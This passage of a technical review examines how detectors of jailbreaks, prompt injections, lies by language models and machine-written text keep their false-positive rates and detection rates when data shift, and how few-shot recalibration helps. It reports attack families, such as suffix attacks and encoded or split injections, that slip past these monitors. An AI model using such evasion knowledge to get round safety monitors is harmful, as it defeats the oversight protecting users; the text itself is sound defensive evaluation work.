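With m = 1, it is (1 − α)ⁿ, so for a budget of 1% and δ = 5%, the company needs 299 benign prompts instead of 99.

| Benign prompts | Threshold | Expected FPR | Chance that the true FPR exceeds 1% | Chance that it exceeds 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Largest score | 9.1% | 90% | 82% |
| 99 | Largest score | 1.0% | 37% | 14% |
| 299 | Largest score | 0.3% | 5% | 0.2% |
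| 999 | 10th largest | 1.0% | 46% | 0.5% |
| 999 | 5th largest | 0.5% | 3% | under 0.1% |

The extra confidence costs some detections, because a higher threshold also lets more attacks through.

For small budgets, the standard deviation of the true FPR is about 1/√m of its mean. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) points out that even with 1,600 calibration examples, the true FPR could be above 1.5% when the nominal FPR is 1%. By the formula, the chance of that is about 3%. The formula also agrees well with an experiment by Yun and colleagues, who drew sets of 100 benign images and set a 5% threshold on each. The standard deviation of the FPR was 2.0 percentage points, and the formula gives 2.1.

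### When the benign data change

These calculations assume that future benign inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration set. Otherwise, a larger calibration set only gives a more precise threshold for the wrong population. Yun and colleagues calibrated their detector on clean images with an FPR budget of 5% and tested it on altered ones. Changes in brightness and contrast had little effect on the FPR, but noise raised it to 35.0% and pixelation to 78.8%. When they reset the threshold on benign images with the same alteration, the FPR returned to between 4.5% and 5.4% in every case.

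Setting a stricter threshold on the source data may not help much. *CyberCane* (2026), a study of phishing detection, set thresholds on two older email collections and tested them on one from 2025. With thresholds that allowed a 1% false positive rate on the older emails, three trained detectors flagged between 20% and 23% of the legitimate 2025 emails. With thresholds that allowed no false positives on the older emails, they still flagged between 8.9% and 13.6%. The detectors caught over 98% of the phishing emails at the 1% setting, so the problem was how they scored legitimate mail.

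*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) describes a guardrail that compares an AI agent's replies with stored text. Its calibrated threshold flagged none of 192 harmless replies, so the true false positive rate on similar replies is probably below 1.6%. But when the request templates and source formats changed, the guardrail flagged 7.8% of harmless replies from one model and 35.9% from another. For the first model, raising the threshold had also reduced the number of positive cases caught from 11 of 19 to 1 of 19.

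Other detectors still separate attacks from harmless inputs well when their scores shift with the data. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a method for finding backdoors, hidden triggers that make a language model produce an attacker's output. The method measures how often the model accepts words proposed by a smaller draft model and treats low acceptance as suspicious. On harmless inputs, the average acceptance rate was 0.83 for maths problems and about 0.68 for summaries, so a threshold chosen on maths would flag many ordinary summaries. Within each kind of task, however, AUROC ranged from 0.874 for summaries to 1.000 for maths. *USAD* (2026), on detecting batches of adversarial images, also attributes false alarms on a newer set of natural images to the threshold, because AUROC was nearly perfect.

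### Jailbreak detectors on real users' prompts

Tehabsim and colleagues carried out the most detailed study of this problem for jailbreak detectors. They tested four detectors that read a language model's internal signals, and one that doesn't:

- MTK compares a prompt's internal representation, layer by layer, with 800 benign and 800 malicious reference prompts.
- GradSafe compares the gradients a prompt produces with those of safe and unsafe examples.
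- HiddenDetect looks for signs of refusal in the model's hidden states.
- A linear probe learns from MTK's reference prompts.
- Windowed perplexity measures how improbable the text itself is.

The language models were Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B. The twelve attack families were SAA, Zulu, AutoDAN, nanoGCG, DrAttack, IJP, JailJudge, PAIR, TAP and three variants of PAP.

Each threshold came from 200 prompts in Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, with a budget of 5%. On other Dolly prompts, MTK's FPR on Llama-2 stayed close to 5%. On 500 benign prompts from ToxicChat, which real users had written, the FPRs were:

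| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |

Sampling error explains only a little of this. Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that with 200 calibration prompts, chance alone could raise the FPR to about 9%, but most of the results are higher. When they calibrated MTK on an equally small sample from ToxicChat, its FPR was lower than with the Dolly threshold. On WildChat, a second collection of real users' prompts, 19 of the 20 detector-model combinations exceeded the budget, and removing prompts with obvious jailbreak wording made little difference. Thresholds also transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly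 to either.

MTK and the linear probe overshot the budget partly because they use Dolly prompts as benign references. Other Dolly prompts therefore get low scores, which lowers the threshold. GradSafe and windowed perplexity also overshot the budget without this overlap, so it can't be the whole explanation.

Resetting the threshold on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts brought MTK's FPR to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but its average TPR over the twelve attack families fell from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama-2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama-3. GradSafe's average TPR fell from 75.4% to 35.0% on Mistral. A developer who reported the higher TPRs next to "5% FPR" would be pairing rates that the detectors don't achieve together on real users' prompts.

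### Ranking failures and operating-point failures

MTK's uneven TPR across attack families doesn't simply follow its AUROC. The table pairs families with a similar AUROC, using thresholds calibrated on ToxicChat:

| Language model | Poorly detected family | AUROC | TPR | Better detected family | AUROC | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | Zulu | 0.902 | 3.4% | JailJudge | 0.895 | 54.8% |
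| Mistral | DrAttack | 0.928 | 12.4% | JailJudge | 0.918 | 55.0% |
| Vicuna | Zulu | 0.866 | 10.8% | PAP (GPT-4) | 0.867 | 47.7% |

If benign and attack scores were normally distributed with equal variance, an AUROC of 0.902 would imply a TPR of 57% at an FPR of 5%. The TPR can be much lower when the attack scores are clustered. If every attack in a family scored exactly at the 90th percentile of benign prompts, AUROC would be 0.90, but a threshold at the 95th percentile would miss them all and one at the 89th would catch them all.

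The SAA prompts might be bunched only because the published set repeats one harmful request with different suffixes. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore built 850 SAA prompts with different requests. MTK still caught only 11.2% of them on Llama-2, 0.7% on Llama-3 and 1.8% on Vicuna. Without the suffix, it caught 93.5% on Llama-2 and 96.9% on Llama-3, so the suffix hid the requests from the detector on these two models.

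Tehabsim and colleagues use the term ranking failure for attacks that a detector ranks poorly, and operating-point failure for attacks that it ranks well but still misses. An operating-point failure can itself have two causes. The threshold may be in the wrong place for the target, or it may be in the right place while a few per cent of benign inputs outscore the attacks. Resetting the threshold on benign target data, at the same budget, separates these cases:

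| AUROC on the target | TPR after resetting the threshold | Diagnosis | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Ranking failure | A different score |
| High | High | Misplaced threshold | The new threshold |
| High | Low | Some benign inputs outscore the attacks | A larger false-positive budget, or a score that separates these inputs better |

MTK's failures on Zulu and SAA are of the last kind, because its threshold already came from real users' prompts. Such failures are common. Of the 16 pairings of four internal detectors with four language models, 11 had at least one family of 50 or more prompts with an AUROC of at least 0.85 and a TPR below 20%. With a budget of 1%, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average. To test whether a target FPR is attainable at all, Shire and Kim choose the threshold using the labels of the difficult benign prompts themselves,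 which no deployed filter could do, and reject any threshold that catches fewer than half of the attacks.

*Confidently Wrong* has examples of a ranking failure and of what is probably a misplaced threshold. The study set each detector's threshold at the 99th percentile of its scores on 399 benign prompts, then kept it fixed on other data. ProtectAI's detector and two sizes of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2 are small classifiers. The judge is a general language model, Qwen2.5-7B, asked whether the text contains an injection. The last two columns are for injections that change what a model does without adding harmful content.

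| Detector | FPR on ordinary documents | FPR on benign prompts from a jailbreak dataset | FPR on benign prompts with trigger words | AUROC on injections in documents | TPR on the same injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI | 39.7% | 1.3% | 46.0% | 0.424 | 30.7% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 86M | 14.5% | 16.6% | 19.2% | 0.625 | 30.7% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 22M | 2.7% | 19.6% | 13.0% | 0.585 | 3.3% |
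| Judge | 0.1% | 8.8% | 2.9% | 0.909 | 19.5% |

With 399 calibration prompts, sampling error could raise a nominal 1% false-positive rate to about 2%, but not to 40%. The first three detectors rank these injections poorly, so a new threshold would do little for them. The judge ranks them well, and its false-positive rate on documents is only a tenth of the target, so there is room to lower its threshold. *Confidently Wrong* calls this a pure calibration failure. That is probably at least partly right, but MTK's results on Zulu show that an AUROC of 0.90 doesn't guarantee many detections at a low FPR. Only resetting the judge's threshold would show how many of the missed attacks it could catch.

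When the study ran the injections on two language models, the ones that the two larger classifiers missed succeeded about as often as the ones they caught.

### Changing the reference prompts

A threshold can also become outdated when the developer changes the detector's reference data. New references change the scores of both benign prompts and attacks, so the developer has to recalibrate, and the detector may catch different attacks at the new operating point.

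Tehabsim and colleagues tested this by replacing 200 of MTK's 800 malicious reference prompts with prompts shaped like SAA attacks. They recalibrated to a 5% budget each time and averaged over three sets of references:

| Language model | TPR on SAA, before | TPR on SAA, after | Mean TPR on the other families, before | Mean TPR on the other families, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 56.4% |
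| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 100% | 56.3% | 49.2% |

The control used ordinary harmful prompts instead of SAA-shaped ones. On Llama-3 and Vicuna, this changed almost nothing, so both the gain on SAA and the loss on other attack families came from the SAA-shaped references. On Llama-2, the control lowered the average for the other families just as much, so the SAA shape of the references doesn't explain that loss. On Mistral, the SAA-shaped references made detection worse for SAA and much worse for the other families. MTK flags prompts whose position among the references is unusual for a benign prompt, so adding malicious examples of an attack doesn't necessarily raise that attack's score.

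Results also depend on which reference set is drawn. When Tehabsim and colleagues drew new reference sets at random for Mistral and kept the test prompts the same, the TPR on SAA ranged from 0% to 100%. Among about 50 random seeds, the one in MTK's published code had the highest average AUROC on three of the language models and the second highest on Llama-2. Tehabsim and colleagues don't guess why, but they recommend reporting results over many reference sets.

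### Scores as probabilities

"Calibration" has a second meaning. A detector's scores are calibrated as probabilities if, for example, 20% of the inputs with a score of 0.2 are malicious. The usual measure sorts inputs into bins by score and averages the gaps:

pooled calibration error = Σ_b (n_b/N)·|mean score in bin b − share of attacks in bin b|

where n_b of the N inputs fall in bin b. *Confidently Wrong* shows that this can hide missed attacks. On 60 harmful injections and 778 benign documents, the larger Prompt-Guard-2 had a pooled error of 0.062, which looks good. Among the attacks alone, the scores were on average 0.907 away from the correct value of 1. Attacks made up only 7% of the inputs, so even this error could add at most about 0.065 to the pooled figure. With a hundred times as many benign documents, it could add less than 0.001.

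The attack-only error is a better warning for a system that treats a low score as evidence of safety, but it doesn't measure how many attacks get through. The same detector caught 78% of those 60 attacks, because its threshold was only 0.004. *Confidently Wrong* stresses that missed attacks had average scores of 0.01 or less on every dataset, and concludes that detectors miss attacks with near-certain confidence. For the three classifiers, much of this follows from the thresholds, which lay between 0.004 and 0.028, because an attack that scored above its detector's threshold wouldn't have counted as missed.

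Better probabilities don't by themselves improve decisions. Temperature scaling, a common correction, stretches or compresses a detector's scores without changing their order, so if the company resets the threshold at the same quantile, the filter flags exactly the same prompts. Improving the order requires refitting part of the model. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, compared calibration methods on eight image tasks and found that better calibration on shifted data often meant worse calibration on familiar data.

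### A threshold from the wrong scores

An error in the calibration code can have as much effect as a distribution shift. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tried to reproduce a lie detector by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, a linear probe with a reported TPR of at least 96% at an FPR of 1%. The probe scores each token of a language model's response, then averages those scores to get the response's score. The threshold should therefore be the 99th percentile of honest responses' average scores, but the released code used the 99th percentile of individual token scores, pooled across all the calibration responses.

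When Cooney and colleagues corrected the threshold, the TPR on a dataset of role-played lies fell from 96% to 73.2%. The correction didn't change the probe or its ranking of responses, so the problem could not have been detected from AUROC. The corrected threshold must be higher, since it catches fewer lies, and the original probably produced more false alarms than the reported 1%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that their thresholds were unstable, and that small changes such as reading a different layer could greatly alter the TPR.

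Cooney and colleagues calibrated their own probes on ordinary answers to instructions, again with a budget of 1%, and then tested them on models trained to lie. Median balanced accuracy for the probes and a related classifier was between 0.81 and 0.85 on models that had only been told to lie, but between 0.50 and 0.65 on models trained to lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of TPR and 1 − FPR, both of which depend on the threshold, so the drop could come from worse ranking, a misplaced threshold or both.

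## Recalibrating with a few examples from the new data

Once the new email system is running, the company can label a few of its messages by hand and adjust the filter. A few-shot recalibration test simulates this with k labelled examples from the target and measures how much of the lost performance they can recover. It also helps identify the cause of the loss, because some adjustments can repair only a misplaced threshold, while others can also repair the ranking.

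### What the defender can adjust

The defender can change anything from a single number to the whole model. The table gives the number of adjustable values for the language model RoBERTa-large. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built a detector of machine-written text on this model.

| What the defender changes | Adjustable values | Can AUROC improve? |
|---|---|---|
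| The threshold | 1 | No |
| The scale of the score | 2 | No, unless the new scale reverses the order |
| A linear last layer | 1,025 | Yes |
| Small adapters inside the model | about 2.6 million | Yes |
| The whole model | 355 million | Yes |

The defender needs a criterion for choosing the new threshold. *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs* (2026) uses the threshold that maximises TPR − FPR on the labelled target images, which also maximises balanced accuracy, (1 + TPR − FPR)/2. In *Just Ask Jev* (2026), a study of detecting alignment failures in AI systems, ten labelled examples were enough to close most of the gap between the default threshold and the best one. Meeting a strict false-positive budget takes far more data, because ten benign examples give almost no information about where the top 1% of benign scores begins.

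Platt scaling, a method from 1999, changes the scale of the score. It turns s(x) into an estimated probability

q(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·s(x) + b)))

with a and b chosen to make the labels of the k examples as likely as possible. If a is positive, q(x) is above 0.5 exactly when s(x) is above −b/a. For a filter that blocks every prompt with q(x) > 0.5, Platt scaling with a = 4 and b = −3 therefore has the same effect as a threshold of 0.75 on the original score.

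The examples should come from the target data. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) rescaled the scores of language models used as judges. In one comparison, Platt scaling fitted on source data worsened the Brier score by 0.018 on average, while Platt scaling fitted on 16 labelled target examples improved it by 0.118.

The share of attacks among the examples matters too. If the company labels ten attacks and ten benign emails, but only 1% of its emails are attacks, q(x) will greatly overestimate the probability of an attack. To correct this, the company has to subtract about 4.6, the natural logarithm of 99, from a·s(x) + b.

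If only prevalence has changed, it is the one thing the defender has to learn from the target. Sun, Song and Hero (2023), in *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers*, first calibrate a detector on plentiful source data and then convert each probability z to

g(z) = w₁z / (w₁z + w₀(1 − z))

where w₁ is the target prevalence divided by the source prevalence, and w₀ is the same ratio for the share of benign inputs. In a simulation with 1,000 source examples and 100 target examples, prevalence fell from 50% to 10%. The mean squared error was 0.013 with this method, 0.029 with the source calibration alone, and 0.060 when they calibrated on the target examples alone.

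The remaining methods change the model itself. Refitting the last layer replaces its weights but keeps the model's internal representation of each text. Adapters also change the representation. LoRA, the kind Shen and colleagues use, adds small trainable matrices to a frozen model. Fine-tuning the whole model is the most flexible option. When Shen and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model on validation data from an unfamiliar domain, accuracy there rose from 72.7% to 91.5%. But with only 20 labelled texts and 1,025 or more weights, many combinations of weights can classify every example correctly, so the result depends on where training starts and how long it runs.

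### Why rescaling cannot improve the ranking

Let P be the attacks in a test set, N the benign inputs, and sᵢ the score of input i. Then

AUROC = (1 / (|P|·|N|)) · Σᵢ∈P Σⱼ∈N [ 1{sᵢ > sⱼ} + ½·1{sᵢ = sⱼ} ]

where 1{…} is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Replace every score s with g(s), where g is strictly increasing. Then g(sᵢ) > g(sⱼ) exactly when sᵢ > sⱼ, and g(sᵢ) = g(sⱼ) exactly when sᵢ = sⱼ. Every term in the sum stays the same, so AUROC does too. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) gives this proof.

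The rest of the ROC curve doesn't change either. The inputs with s > τ are exactly those with g(s) > g(τ), so every operating point is still available at a new threshold. Rescaling therefore cannot raise the TPR at an FPR of 1% or the highest balanced accuracy any threshold can reach.

Recalibrating a classifier can change its decisions at a fixed threshold. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) recalibrated ADNEX, a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, with a method similar to Platt scaling. The TPR rose and the share of benign cases classified correctly fell, while the ranking of patients stayed the same.

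If AUROC rises on the same test examples after an adjustment, the detector must have learned a different ranking. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026) uses this argument to compare two ways of training classifiers that judge whether a question is answerable. On one dataset, the AUROC was 0.923 with one choice of negative training examples and 0.947 with another, a difference that no rescaling could have produced. *proxymate* (2026) concludes that a detector with a poor ranking needs retraining, new features or a replacement.

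Recalibration is guaranteed to preserve AUROC only if the defender applies the same strictly increasing function to every input. If a is negative, Platt scaling reverses the order, so an AUROC of A becomes 1 − A. A function with flat stretches, such as one that sorts scores into bins, can change AUROC by creating ties. *CaliPPer* (2026), a method for predicting molecular binding, lets a and b vary between inputs so that recalibration can change the ranking.

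A company can break the last condition by accident if it recalibrates each channel separately. Suppose attacks in chats score 0.4 and benign chats 0.2, while attacks in emails score 0.8 and benign emails 0.6. AUROC is 1 within each channel. With equal numbers of all four kinds, the pooled AUROC is 0.75, because attacks in chats score below benign emails. Subtracting 0.4 from every email score raises the pooled AUROC to 1 without changing the ranking within either channel.

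*When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) found this effect in real scores. In 239 pairs of scoring methods, one method had the higher AUROC on every task, but in 66 of those pairs, some mix of tasks could reverse the order of the pooled AUROCs. Rescaling scores within each task by a strictly increasing function removed all 66 reversals without changing any within-task AUROC. An evaluator should therefore check for a gain within each channel before concluding that the ranking has improved.

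### Dividing up the loss

Because a new threshold leaves the ranking alone, an evaluator can separate threshold errors from ranking errors. Suppose a filter has a balanced accuracy of 0.95 in distribution and 0.70 on the target with everything frozen. With the best possible threshold for the target, the same scores give 0.85. A filter refitted with k target examples reaches 0.88, and the within-target control reaches 0.94. The total loss of 0.25 then has four parts:

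| Step | Part of the loss | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 0.15 | A misplaced threshold |
| 0.85 to 0.88 | 0.03 | Ranking errors that k examples can repair |
| 0.88 to 0.94 | 0.06 | Errors that ample target data can repair but k examples can't |
| 0.94 to 0.95 | 0.01 | A slightly harder target |

In this case, 60% of the loss comes from the threshold. The company should reset it first and then decide whether closing the remaining 0.09 gap to the control is worth the cost of labelling more data.

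The first part assumes that the evaluator knows the best threshold, which requires labels for the whole target set. If a threshold chosen with k examples gives 0.83, the company recovers only 0.13 of the 0.15. Choosing the best threshold on the test data also inflates its score slightly, so the evaluator should choose the threshold on one half of the target data and measure its score on the other half.

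The refitted filter also has a threshold, which the defender probably chose with the same k examples. If that filter could reach 0.90 with its best threshold, refitting has added 0.05 by improving the ranking, and a badly placed threshold has taken away 0.02. Comparing the filters at both their best and their actual thresholds separates these effects.

The last two parts depend on the control, which needs the same features as the original filter and about as much training data. Otherwise, the 0.01 also includes differences between the detectors. The parts can be negative, for example if the target is easier than the source or if refitting makes the filter worse.

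How the loss splits also depends on the measure. Balanced accuracy ignores prevalence, so pure label shift adds nothing to the loss. But balanced accuracy weights both error rates equally, and a company with an FPR budget of 1% could get a very different split by measuring TPR at that budget. With 500 attacks and 500 benign prompts, a balanced accuracy of 0.88 has a standard error of about 0.01, so if the part of the loss attributed to a harder target is that small, the evaluator can't tell whether the target is harder.

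### Adapting a detector of machine-written text

Shen and colleagues fine-tuned detectors on four benchmarks: IntelLabs (peer reviews), MAGE (ten kinds of text), FAID (academic writing) and MIRAGE (five kinds of text). They then tested each detector on all four. Each cell gives the AUROC, then the TPR at 1% FPR.

| Tested on | Trained on IntelLabs | Trained on MAGE | Trained on FAID | Trained on MIRAGE |
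|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelLabs | 1.000 / 0.999 | 0.931 / 0.529 | 0.949 / 0.832 | 0.995 / 0.891 |
| MAGE | 0.533 / 0.034 | 0.982 / 0.801 | 0.551 / 0.035 | 0.605 / 0.119 |
| FAID | 0.785 / 0.340 | 0.718 / 0.038 | 0.997 / 0.924 | 0.920 / 0.042 |
| MIRAGE | 0.752 / 0.262 | 0.787 / 0.242 | 0.828 / 0.375 | 0.976 / 0.784 |

A detector could have a high AUROC on a new benchmark and still be unusable. The detector trained only on MIRAGE had an AUROC of 0.920 on FAID but caught only 4.2% of machine-written texts at an FPR of 1%. Training on several benchmarks other than FAID didn't solve the problem, and the best detector trained this way had a lower AUROC on FAID, 0.828.

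To find out what goes wrong, Shen and colleagues studied a milder shift. They trained on nine of MAGE's ten domains, tested on the tenth, and repeated this for every domain. The detector gave 99.4% of the test texts a score of at most 0.05 or at least 0.95, but only 69% of these confident scores were right. Nearly all the errors were false alarms. The detector gave 60.4% of the 5,000 human-written texts a score of at least 0.95, which indicates near-certainty that a text is machine-generated.

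Much of this loss comes from the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector's accuracy on these texts was about 69%. With a separate threshold for each domain, set to allow 1% false positives, its average TPR was 0.588, which corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 0.79. But a domain's threshold usually has to lie among scores very close to 1, and ten human-written texts are far too few to find it.

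Shen and colleagues therefore tried to improve the ranking with a small amount of target data. They used first-order MAML, a method that looks for a good starting point for later training. It treats each source domain as a separate task and repeats four steps:

1. Take ten human-written and ten machine-written texts from a source domain.
2. Starting from the current adapter weights θ, take three gradient steps on these texts, each of the form θ ← θ − η·∇L(θ), where L is the classification error and η the step size.
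3. Measure the error of the adapted detector on other texts from the same domain.
4. Move the original starting point in the direction that would reduce this error.

After 2,000 rounds, they adapted the detector to the held-out domain by applying the same three gradient steps to ten texts per class. They also combined the adapted detector with the unchanged one. The table gives averages over the ten held-out domains of MAGE and over five domains of HC3, an older collection of human and ChatGPT answers that none of the detectors had trained on.

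| Detector | AUROC, MAGE | TPR at 1% FPR, MAGE | AUROC, HC3 | TPR at 1% FPR, HC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.934 | 0.588 | 0.988 | 0.896 |
| Adapted | 0.938 | 0.625 | 0.989 | 0.860 |
| Combined | 0.947 | 0.690 | 0.989 | 0.921 |

The thresholds in this table come from the human-written test texts, so the differences in TPR reflect changes in ranking among the highest-scoring texts. Adaptation raised the TPR on seven of the ten MAGE domains and lowered it on three. The combination did better than the unchanged detector on nine of the ten.

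On HC3, adaptation alone lowered the average TPR, mostly because the TPR on open-domain questions fell from 0.888 to 0.642. Without that domain, the average would have risen from 0.898 to 0.915. A company that adapted its detector to open-domain questions would have done better to leave it unchanged, even though the average AUROC over HC3 hardly changed.

The combined score is

p = w·p_u + (1 − w)·p_a, with w = 2·|p_u − 0.5|

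where p_u is the unchanged detector's score and p_a the adapted detector's. This gives the unchanged detector the most weight when it is most confident, which seems odd given how often it is confidently wrong. The formula works because the adapted detector can reorder texts whose scores are nearly equal. If p_u = 1 − ε for a very small ε, the combined score is about 1 − ε·(3 − 2p_a). Suppose the unchanged detector gives a human-written text 0.999 and a machine-written one 0.998, while the adapted detector gives them 0 and 1. The combined scores are 0.997 and 0.998, which puts the two texts in the right order.

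Remapping the scores of either detector alone would not have matched the combination of the two. Shen and colleagues used target labels to estimate the best remapping of each detector's scores, including remappings that change their order. The average TPR was 0.577 for the unchanged detector and 0.597 for the adapted one, compared with 0.690 for the combination. The 0.690 is probably somewhat optimistic because they chose the weighting after comparing several on the same ten domains. The best fixed weighting reached 0.636.

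### Why the curve has to start at zero

Shen and colleagues also varied the number of target examples per class on HC3. The adapted detector's TPR was 0.873 with 5 examples, 0.864 with 10, 0.877 with 20 and 0.873 with 50. They suggest that the benefit comes mainly from the starting point the method learned on the source domains, and only slightly from the target examples.

To test this, an evaluator needs a control with k = 0, which uses the same starting point and no target examples. The unchanged detector can't serve as that control, because it never went through the extra training on source domains. Let V be the performance of the unchanged detector, M₀ that of the new starting point, and Mₖ that of the detector after adaptation to k examples per class. Then

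Mₖ − V = (M₀ − V) + (Mₖ − M₀)

The first bracket is the effect of the extra source training, and the second is the effect of the target labels. Shen and colleagues report V and Mₖ but not M₀, because their curve starts at k = 5. If M₀ is 0.87, the labels contribute nothing. If M₀ is 0.70, the first five examples per class produce nearly all of the gain and the rest add nothing. Both values of M₀ are consistent with a flat curve from k = 5 to k = 50.

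The gain on MAGE seems more likely to come from the starting point than from adaptation, since three gradient steps with a step size of 0.001 may barely move the weights. But the curve comes from HC3, where adaptation lowered the average TPR, so it is weak evidence about the source of that gain. If the starting point accounts for the whole gain, a company with no labelled data can use it without labelling any.

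### What the added examples contain

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) included a test without target examples. The probes used the activations of Llama-3.3-70B to find conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. The researchers trained the probes on synthetic conversations, then fine-tuned them on samples, half of them high-stakes, from the datasets used for testing. With as few as 32 samples, the mean AUROC improved noticeably.

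McKenzie and colleagues also trained probes on the same samples without any synthetic data. These did worse than the fine-tuned probes, even with 256 samples, so the synthetic data still helped when a fair amount of target data was available. The fine-tuned probes also outperformed a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, but that comparison is uneven because the prompted model received none of the new samples. The researchers did not fine-tune their larger language-model classifiers on these samples either, and doing so might have improved them as much as the probes or more.

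The samples in that experiment included both classes, but Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, added only attacks. The classifier had not been trained on obfuscated attacks (for example, instructions encoded in base64) or on attacks split into pieces for the model to reassemble. Akhi added 24 such attacks to a training set of 4,212 prompts and retrained the classifier. Accuracy on the remaining attacks of these types and 418 benign prompts rose from 66.7% to 96.5%. Adding 48 or 120 attacks gave no further improvement.

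The gain wasn't just a matter of memorised templates. On attacks that shared no template components with the 24 examples, accuracy rose from 80.6% to 97.6%. But none of the benign prompts in training used encoding or splitting, so the classifier could learn to treat these formats themselves as signs of an attack. Akhi checked this with 200 new prompts in unfamiliar formats, half of them harmless:

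| Prompts | Correct without the 24 attacks | Correct with the 24 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded, malicious | 23.3% | 96.0% |
| Encoded, benign | 92.0% | 9.3% |
| Split, malicious | 96.0% | 100.0% |
| Split, benign | 76.7% | 35.3% |

Balanced accuracy fell from 0.58 to 0.53 on encoded prompts and from 0.86 to 0.68 on split prompts. The classifier caught far more encoded attacks but became worse at telling them from harmless encoded text. These results use a threshold of 0.5, so a new threshold might recover some of the lost accuracy. Adding harmless encoded prompts along with the attacks, as Akhi plans to do, would probably have been better.

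Factories have the opposite problem, with plenty of normal examples and hardly any defects. Han, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, adjust detectors of product defects with at most eight images that someone has checked and found normal. They compare these images at each position and find the directions in which the features differ. For k images, there are at most k − 1 such directions. They then remove the variation along these directions from every new image:

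f′ = f − V·Vᵀ·(f − μ)

Here f is the feature vector at one position, μ is its mean over the k images, and the columns of V are the directions. Variation in lighting between the normal images, for example, then has less influence on the score. This step changes the features before the detector computes its score, so it can improve the ranking without labelled defects. On two benchmarks with changes in lighting or viewpoint, the average gain in AUROC across seven detectors was 13.8 percentage points.

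The method depends on the images really being normal. If one of them shows a scratch, the scratch adds to the variation that the method removes, and the detector may become less sensitive to similar scratches. Han and colleagues tested this by replacing some of the eight images with defective ones. On the benchmark MVTec AD 2, AUROC changed by the following numbers of percentage points:

| Defective images among the eight | Mean of seven detectors | PatchCore | AnomalyDINO |
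|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +18.3 | +14.8 | +10.3 |
| 1 | +15.0 | +11.7 | +7.3 |
| 2 | +11.4 | +8.0 | +4.2 |
| 3 | +5.6 | +2.6 | +0.1 |
| 4 | +1.7 | −1.7 | −3.0 |

Mislabelling one of the eight examples lowers performance by a few points, while mislabelling four makes some detectors worse than they were without any adjustment. It takes fewer mislabelled examples to reduce their ability to locate a defect within the image. A company that recalibrates its filter on supposedly benign emails has a similar problem if attackers can send it emails, so an evaluator should repeat the test with a few mislabelled examples.

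### Rules for a fair test

The evaluator has to keep the k examples, and anything closely related to them, out of the test set. MVTec AD 2 has several photographs of the same scene under different lighting. When Han and colleagues removed every photograph of a scene they had used for recalibration, the gains in AUROC became smaller but remained positive for six of the seven detectors. Similarly, the evaluator has to exclude prompts that share a template or sender with the k examples. The evaluator also has to test the original and recalibrated detectors on the same data. The glaucoma study uses 10% of the target images to choose a threshold, then compares the old and new thresholds on the remaining 90%.

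One draw of k examples can be unusually lucky or unlucky. Duan, Zhou and Li (2026), in *Fight Poison with Poison*, trained detectors of machine-written text on small samples with three random seeds. The table gives the mean accuracy on one dataset and its spread across seeds, in per cent:

| Detector | 32 examples | 64 examples | 128 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 86.1 ± 1.0 | 99.4 ± 0.6 | 95.5 ± 6.7 |
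| CoCo | 92.2 ± 3.4 | 89.8 ± 1.4 | 99.6 ± 0.2 |
| PECOLA | 50.2 ± 0.4 | 93.8 ± 5.5 | 99.9 ± 0.1 |

With 32 examples, PECOLA did no better than guessing, but with 128 it was the best of the three. RoBERTa-base did worse on average with 128 examples than with 64, and the large spread across its runs suggests that at least one went badly. Any of these detectors could come out ahead in a comparison that uses only one number of examples.

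The glaucoma study draws its calibration sets 200 times. The 200 results aren't independent, because they reuse the same images and networks, so the study calculates its confidence intervals from three separately trained networks instead. A company gets only one draw, so the evaluator should also report the results for the worst tenth of draws. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), the AUROC of probes fitted on ten pairs of examples had a standard deviation of only 0.014 across 50 draws, but an individual draw could be up to about 0.08 from the typical result.

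Competing methods should get the same labels. Han and colleagues gave their method and three simpler corrections the same eight images. On three detectors and the two shifted benchmarks, their method raised AUROC by 12.9 points on average, while none of the others raised it by more than 1.8, so the extra images alone don't explain the gain.

The label budget has to include every label the result depends on. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* points out that its probes need ten pairs of texts from each source distribution, so a company with four channels would have to label 80 texts. Labels used to set thresholds count too. Shen and colleagues adapt with ten human-written texts per domain, but they use about 500 more to set the thresholds for their TPRs.

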